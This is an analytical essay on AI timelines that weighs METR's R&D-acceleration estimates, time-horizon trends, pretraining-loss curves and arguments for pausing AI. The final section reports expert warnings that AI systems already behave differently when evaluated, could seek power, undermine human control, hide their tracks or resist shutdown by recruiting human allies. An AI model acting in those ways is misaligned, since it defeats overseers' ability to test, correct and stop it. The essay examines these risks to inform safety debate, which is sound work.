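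Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's model Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. He thinks the data on unreleased internal models rule this out.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR is much less sure of the 80% figure and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused it.

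Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers, and that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

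### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's estimate when they forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
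| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up from AI that company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
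| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods draw heavily on the same recent burst of progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The simple feedback model gives 2027 only if we assume that software improvements can sustain an explosion by themselves, which sceptics dispute.

The February date has a different problem. The August model had given almost no chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures, so by keeping only the runs that match it, they rely on the most extreme results of a model that had just failed badly. When they also require a match with an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later. They looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusions. They published in a hurry and warn of possible errors, though they doubt that any would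 undermine their main conclusions.

Some of these dates may also be too late. Several of the methods extend the recent pace without allowing for any further speed-up from automation. A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress would also probably require making every employee more than 1.7 times as productive, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

Mowshowitz, who also takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

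### From a 27-hour task to a month of work

METR's time horizons provide a separate argument for short timelines. METR estimates them from models' results on more than a hundred software tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the 50% horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, so the time until models reach a one-month horizon is

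3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 3.6 × 2.6 ≈ 9.5 months

which would be around September 2027. This assumes that the 27-hour figure is accurate, that the doubling time stays the same, and that month-long tasks differ from day-long ones only in length. Even then, a model would complete only half of the month-long tasks, and they would all be tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, a one-month horizon is about 14 months away. If it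 is 2.3 times longer, a one-month horizon is about five months away. Both waits are short because even a large error in the starting point amounts to only one or two doublings.

A change in the doubling time would matter more. METR may have recruited more skilled people to attempt the harder tasks, a possible source of bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the human times on those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be different.

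Each doubling of task length also may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago. It also shows that difficulty can rise faster at some task lengths than at others, and nobody yet knows how it rises for tasks that take between a day and a month.

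Growth could also speed up. An AI that could handle a project of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that people strongly disagree about whether to expect faster growth.

### Why the wait could be longer

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly, but his median date for full automation is 2040. He discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo in a November 2026 podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). According to the host's summary, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The host was surprised by how much they agreed.

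Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI becomes so much more efficient at using them that about ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

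One reason for doubt is that experiments take time and computing power however fast AI writes the code. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If coding takes half the time and AI makes it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. But the limit rises as AI takes over other parts of the job. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 5.3. Researchers can also use AI to design better experiments and so need fewer of them. METR didn't find a bottleneck, which is evidence that this limit isn't close. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

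Data could be another constraint. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel funded that compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Patel adds that the gains in public datasets came mainly from better filtering and from synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. An AI that can do those researchers' work could presumably improve the data too, so the result may be less of a problem than it seems for the idea that AI can improve itself on a fixed supply of data. This argument works better for text than for skills that hardly anyone writes down, such as how to manage a difficult client over several months.

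Physical work would take longer still, since someone has to build the machines. Erdil expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those are bold predictions for someone with a median of 2040, but robots would still be a long way from doing the work of electricians and nurses. If "full automation" includes that work, part of the gap between Erdil's dates and Kokotajlo's comes from the definition.

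Adoption also takes time. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that AI research might come to improve itself, but argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a strong argument against expecting the economy to change overnight, but a weaker one against AGI arriving soon, because most definitions of AGI concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

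LEAP's experts also expect a long wait, with a median of 2050 if AGI comes this century. In the same survey, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The typical expert therefore seems to expect about 20 years between AI reaching that level in programming and outperforming leading professionals in every office job, which may partly explain the late date for AGI.

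The 2030 date already looks too late. METR estimated in May 2026 that Mythos could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would have reached eight hours by about October. The experts may still be right that there is a large gap between software tasks and the rest of office work, but being wrong by years about the easier milestone is a reason to trust them less about the harder one.

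### Tests and ordinary work

The best evidence for a longer wait comes from attempts to use AI on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons inferred from tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model whose test scores imply it can handle a 33-hour task would manage only about an hour of real research work.

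A factor of 33 is a large gap, but it is only about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend as the tests, it would be about 18 months behind. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the test results predicted. If the gap keeps widening, the test trend is a poor guide to when AI will do real work. But four months is a short period, and Naam derives his test-based horizons from a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

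Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although two of the six lead its capability index. Models can improve a lot while still falling short of a standard like this, and a pass-or-fail result would not show that improvement.

METR has also begun testing models' judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting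 better at hard-to-score tasks.

### Sutskever's explanation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, offered an explanation for this kind of gap in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests while having so little economic effect. His example was a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

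Sutskever suggested that models get high test scores but do disappointing work partly because of how companies choose training tasks. In pretraining, developers use nearly all the text they can get. In reinforcement learning, they have to decide which tasks to include, and they tend to choose ones that resemble the tests because they want good scores when they release the model. He thinks models don't generalise well, so practice on these tasks does little to improve their work on others.

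Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like an extreme version of the first student, since developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

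He also pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text in a pretraining set and knows much less than a model, but understands what they do know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Patel asked whether evolution might have done the equivalent of pretraining for humans. Sutskever thought it might have given them some advantages, such as emotions that tell a person early on whether a decision is going well. By contrast, a model in ordinary reinforcement learning may take thousands of steps before it gets any score.

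His conclusion was that companies needed new ideas, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

### The results since then

Two tests have since changed the evidence considerably. One of them, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

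ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

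These results show that models' poor performance on freelance work and unfamiliar puzzles was not a lasting limit. Anyone who took Sutskever's remark to mean that models would stay bad at such work for years was wrong. The freelance result is especially informative because a person, rather than an automated check, has to judge the work. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three projects in five, and a freelance project usually comes with a written brief, which many jobs don't.

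These scores don't show whether models now generalise more like people. Sutskever's first student would also improve on both tests with enough practice. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a new set of puzzles, one after training on a hundred similar puzzles and the other after training on a hundred thousand. Their scores are the same, but only the first model comes close to learning as efficiently as a person. Once a test is public, developers can produce large amounts of similar practice material, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they did. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also shows how much results depend on the software around the model. Software adapted to a model may only remove an obstacle unrelated to reasoning, or it may provide help that the model wouldn't have on a new problem.

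A better test of Sutskever's claim would measure how much training on related tasks a model needs to reach a given score. Developers would have to disclose what they trained the model on, or testers would have to keep inventing tasks unlike any the developers had anticipated.

It is less clear how much the answer affects when AGI arrives. If developers can cheaply produce practice material for every kind of office work, AI could automate that work without learning as efficiently as a person. But if many jobs depend on knowledge that exists only inside one company, or on results that take a year to appear, practice material will be scarce and poor generalisation will hold AI back for much longer.

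### Whether skill at AI research would be enough

Those who expect AGI soon also reply that AI only needs to be good at AI research, not at everything, before progress accelerates, and that the resulting AI can be more general. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear relatively quickly once this happens.

Patel makes this argument in detail, and his view carries some weight because he spent much of the previous 18 months arguing that models learn poorly, which limits their usefulness. He still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. As he puts it, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because machines can check many measures of success in AI research, such as pretraining loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves, and how quickly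 it masters a game it has never seen. He also points out that advances in AI often help with problems other than the one they were meant for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it now underlies systems that write programs and generate images.

Patel also discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI lies in choosing what to measure. She says someone has to turn a vague goal such as good judgement into a score that a model can't cheat, and mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel replies that real improvements in intelligence show up on many measures, so no single measure has to be perfect.

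That is a reasonable answer for a large advance like the transformer. It is less convincing for the routine work of finding out what a model still can't do, which requires someone to design a good test. METR asked models to do almost exactly this, and its staff judged every attempt useless. For now, that result is evidence against the earliest dates, because people would have to keep doing this part of AI research themselves. It would count for much less if METR's staff began to find the designs useful. That change would be a clearer sign that AI is close to automating its own research than another doubling of the time horizon on software tasks.

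## What measurements of prediction error say about the pace of progress

Forecasts based on time horizons depend on which tasks are in the test. Pretraining loss requires no tasks, since it only measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It also follows scaling laws, the most reliable formulas found in deep learning. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses over several years, and OpenAI's losses had suddenly begun to fall much faster. Some people took this as strong evidence that AGI is close.

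### What the formula predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models of various sizes in 2022 and fitted the results with

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a model cannot reliably predict the name that follows "My sister's name is", however much it is trained.

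Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The computing power needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so ten times as much pays for about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. The loss is then

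1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.07, or less than 4%. A second tenfold increase lowers it by 0.05 and a third by 0.036. The third takes a hundred times as much additional computing power as the first and lowers the loss by about half as much. If a company multiplies its computing power by the same factor every year, the formula predicts that its loss will fall by less each year.

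The constants come from fitting a curve to experiments, and they depend on the text, the tokens and the fitting method. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data read off one of DeepMind's charts, they put the floor at 1.82. With their constants, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about 0.05. Even so, OpenAI used this approach to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Finzi and colleagues' guarantee for language models, which allows a gap of about 1.8 nats, is far too loose for predictions like this.

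Theorists can partly explain the shape of the curve. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language contains a few common patterns and many rare ones, and that networks learn the most useful patterns first. If the k-th pattern contributes an amount proportional to 1/k^(1+α) to the loss, all the patterns after the n-th contribute a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which has the same form as the terms in the scaling law. With an α of 0.34, learning ten times as many patterns removes a little over half of the remaining loss. However, the exponent comes from an assumption about how rare the patterns are.

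### OpenAI's sudden break

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* consider this a very good test because they know the code isn't public, and they joke that a model *is* its loss on that code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, since the text is different and code is easier to predict than prose.

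In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures OpenAI had published for 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of four to ten times.

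The earlier rate of 0.022 a year averages two very different periods. The loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, the loss then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from a dip for the unusually large GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The "seven times faster" figure therefore partly reflects how badly pretraining had stalled.

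The measurements could also be misleading because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11% even though the model is just as good. That could hide some progress after GPT-4, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

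Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One of his concerns is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them better at predicting code in particular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 downloadable models on code, web text and other material. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, so using code as the test material probably matters little. But the 19 did not include OpenAI's leading models, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

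Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also shows loss falling over time. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes can be compared, because each company tests on its own code. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The speed-up may be less clear because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

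### Why the loss fell faster

LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that most of the jump came from a backlog. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

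A rough calculation suggests that such a backlog could be large enough. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. If the same holds for OpenAI's code, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 requires the equivalent of about six times as much computing power if the floor is 0.3, and about seventy times as much if it is 0.6. Better algorithms can supply part of this, because they reach the same performance with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put this gain at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Two years of such gains would be equivalent to multiplying computing power by about eight to sixteen, and a tenfold increase in actual computing power would raise that to at least eighty.

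Those estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high for pretraining alone. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it a further 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Two years at that rate, with ten times the computing power, would give a gain of about 35-fold, enough for the lower floor but not the higher one. However, some improvements may work better in larger models than Patel and Han could train.

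If any of these rates had stayed constant, the decline would have slowed gradually. If a backlog didn't cause the break, algorithms or computing power must have started improving much faster in 2026. AI could have caused this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that extra research labour from AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. But doubling OpenAI's earlier rate would bring it only to 0.044 a year, far below 0.156. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training algorithms, but he says this could conceivably happen "as soon as 2027", so he seems to place most of that effect in the future.

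I think the backlog explains much of the sharp break at OpenAI. Anthropic's curve supports this, since Anthropic had no long stall and its break was less distinct. But Anthropic's loss does seem to have started falling somewhat faster, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain that.

Later models should help separate these explanations. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used the old research and the spare computing power. That hadn't happened by November, because the unreleased internal model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fast decline could continue without unusually large increases in computing power. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI hasn't published. It would show how much of the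 fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Even a correct explanation of the falling loss would only partly explain what models can do. oaoage gives these figures from Kaplan's post, in which the index combines scores on many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
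| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and so doesn't affect the base model's loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

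A model can also become much more useful with little change in its loss, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether a program works, and a model's probability for the right one rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but the average falls by only 0.002. Conversely, a large drop in average loss could come from better guesses about formatting and variable names.

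Ivanov estimated how much progress isn't reflected in loss by fitting a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models. The share would probably change if developers divided their effort differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

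At OpenAI, capability and prediction loss began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability began rising faster when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during that period. In Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, even though GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. When the loss fell quickly in 2026, the general capability indices did not start rising faster.

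METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. A model's test score depends on how good its base model is and on how much it gains from using extra output tokens before it answers. That gain can grow while the loss stays the same, and it raises scores on tests that let models write as much as they like. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from better base models since. In an invented example, suppose token use added 14 points and pretraining 1 in one year, and each added about 7 the next. The loss would show a dramatic break, but the total score would rise by about 15 points in both years.

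This explanation fits the known history well, but METR published it in a less thoroughly reviewed note and presents it only as a possibility. To test it, someone could give old and new models the same strict limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, the new base models should show a bigger jump under that limit than they do on the usual tests. The note also leaves open the harder question of why the gains from better use of tokens would slow at about the time that pretraining improved.

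### From a loss to a date

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post says he expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in about five or six months. At 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three years. The scaling law can't be used to choose between these rates, because it relates loss to weights and data, not to time. A forecaster also needs estimates of how fast computing power is growing and algorithms are improving, and the dispute about the 2026 break is over those estimates.

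The fast rate can't last indefinitely either. If the loss kept falling linearly at that rate, it would go from 0.76 to zero in under five years, which would mean predicting every token of unseen code with certainty. The decline has to slow as the loss approaches its lowest achievable value, but nobody knows what that value is. Pachocki lists this as one of the difficulties with his proposal to use loss as a shared limit on development.

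Reaching a loss of 0.69 would not mean reaching AGI, and Pachocki's "transformative" is too vague to be a testable prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between a loss of 0.76 and groundbreaking mathematics was made only after a model had already done such mathematics. AGI might also arrive without a lower loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that further post-training could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers.

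Scaling laws are still useful for a narrower kind of forecast. A developer that has chosen a model's size, data and training method can predict the loss before paying for the full training run, and Kaplan says the loss can help forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. The published curves also weaken the argument that AGI is far off because pretraining had run out of improvements by 2025. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen a great deal since then, whatever the cause.

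To estimate when AGI will arrive this way, forecasters would need a second formula that uses a model's loss and post-training to predict how much of a real job it can do. Ivanov's formula does something similar for an index of test scores, and it accounts for 90% of the variation among his 19 models. But it uses the release date as a stand-in for everything that happens after pretraining, so it would forecast future progress mainly by assuming that improvements made after pretraining continue at the same pace.

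## The case that uncertainty calls for slowing down or pausing

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss, but not what a much more capable model would do with its abilities. Nobody knows when such a model will exist, either. Many people who worry about AI see this ignorance as a reason to slow down. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can reliably predict how an AI system much more capable than today's will behave.
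2. A system capable of escaping human control may arrive soon, before anyone has learned to predict its behaviour.
3. If people lost control of such a system, they might never get it back.
4. When a project could cause an irreversible disaster, its developers should have to show that it is safe before going ahead.
5. Developers should therefore not build much more capable systems until they can show that those systems are safe.

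Premise 1 rests on the lack of a theory of how models generalise. No method tried so far can reliably predict how training will change a model's behaviour in new situations, and generalisation bounds don't cover those situations.

People can show that something is safe without a theory of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did to their patients. Developers could rely on tests of AI models in the same way if the models didn't detect that they were being tested. But Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, warns that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants, as Gibbs reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

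Premise 2 depends on AGI timelines. It matters even if AGI isn't likely soon, as long as the chance is large enough to worry about given how long preparations would take.

Premise 3 depends partly on how people would respond in an emergency. In the lectures Gibbs describes, Christiano argued that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. Ordinary citizens might not know whether the AI was out of control or a government was abusing it. This scenario is plausible but speculative, since all known incidents have been small enough to recover from.

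Premise 4 is a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof, and no experiment could settle it.

### Ignorance, or a specific danger?

Being unable to predict what a system will do is not in itself a reason to expect disaster. Advocates of slowing down disagree about how much they can claim beyond this unpredictability.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, bases his case for a pause on uncertainty more than most advocates do. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses this rough number to convey that several basic debates about AI's future and safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and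 he wants a pause now.

A probability that mainly expresses ignorance can change with how the outcomes are divided. Someone who knows nothing and considers two outcomes, survival and extinction, may put extinction at 50%. If they split survival into "developers solve the problem" and "the problem was never serious", they might put extinction at 33% without having learned anything new.

But the argument also works with much smaller probabilities. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is unsure how worried to be, but he describes the reasoning of Jacob Tsimerman, who turned from mathematics to AI safety after winning a Fields Medal. Tsimerman reasons that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. He has founded an institute where mathematicians can work on the missing theory, but he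 admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more in the short term.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods and understanding. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares says that today's models already show signs of strange drives. If developers make AI much smarter without fixing this, he expects it to rearrange the world for its own purposes and kill people as a side effect.

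This may seem to contradict premise 1, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict the behaviour of a system they call unpredictable. Yudkowsky usually answers with an analogy to chess, where an amateur can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The analogy is good if the AI is playing against us, but it doesn't help settle whether the AI would be, which is the main point in dispute.

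Christiano's position is more moderate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he points out that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

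In a November interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. It isn't clear that he had become more worried about the coming year, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio.

### What would stop, and for how long

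Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to enforce a worldwide ban by treaty. In their book, they suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Miotti (2026) also calls for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Christiano's proposal is narrower. According to Patel, he wants the leading companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. He worries that a company might build a dangerous system, decide to hold it back, and then have it stolen. Holding it back would then achieve very little, and the company might feel unable to slow down even if its own models were going wrong.

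Accounts differ on when Christiano's pause would end. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, mentions only better security as a condition for ending it, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says alignment would also have to be ready. A company could show that its security had improved by having outside experts try to break into its computers. Nobody yet has a comparable test for alignment, so a pause that also required alignment could last for decades.

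In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a pause that a single company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could start. The company would stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities, and move the staff to alignment research and products. It would resume training if the pause failed to persuade other companies to stop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there were probably fewer than ten people in the world whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down.

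Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander supports a global pause but opposes the idea that careful companies must stop even if their rivals carry on. If a global pause proves impossible, he would like the careful companies to stay ahead and stop together at the last moment. A joint lead of six months would give them that long to work on alignment, with help from AI systems that are almost superintelligent. He calls this plan dangerous, and it requires companies to recognise the last moment when it comes. Irving's plan has a related weakness, since a company would have to decide whether its rivals were following. As Irving notes, companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

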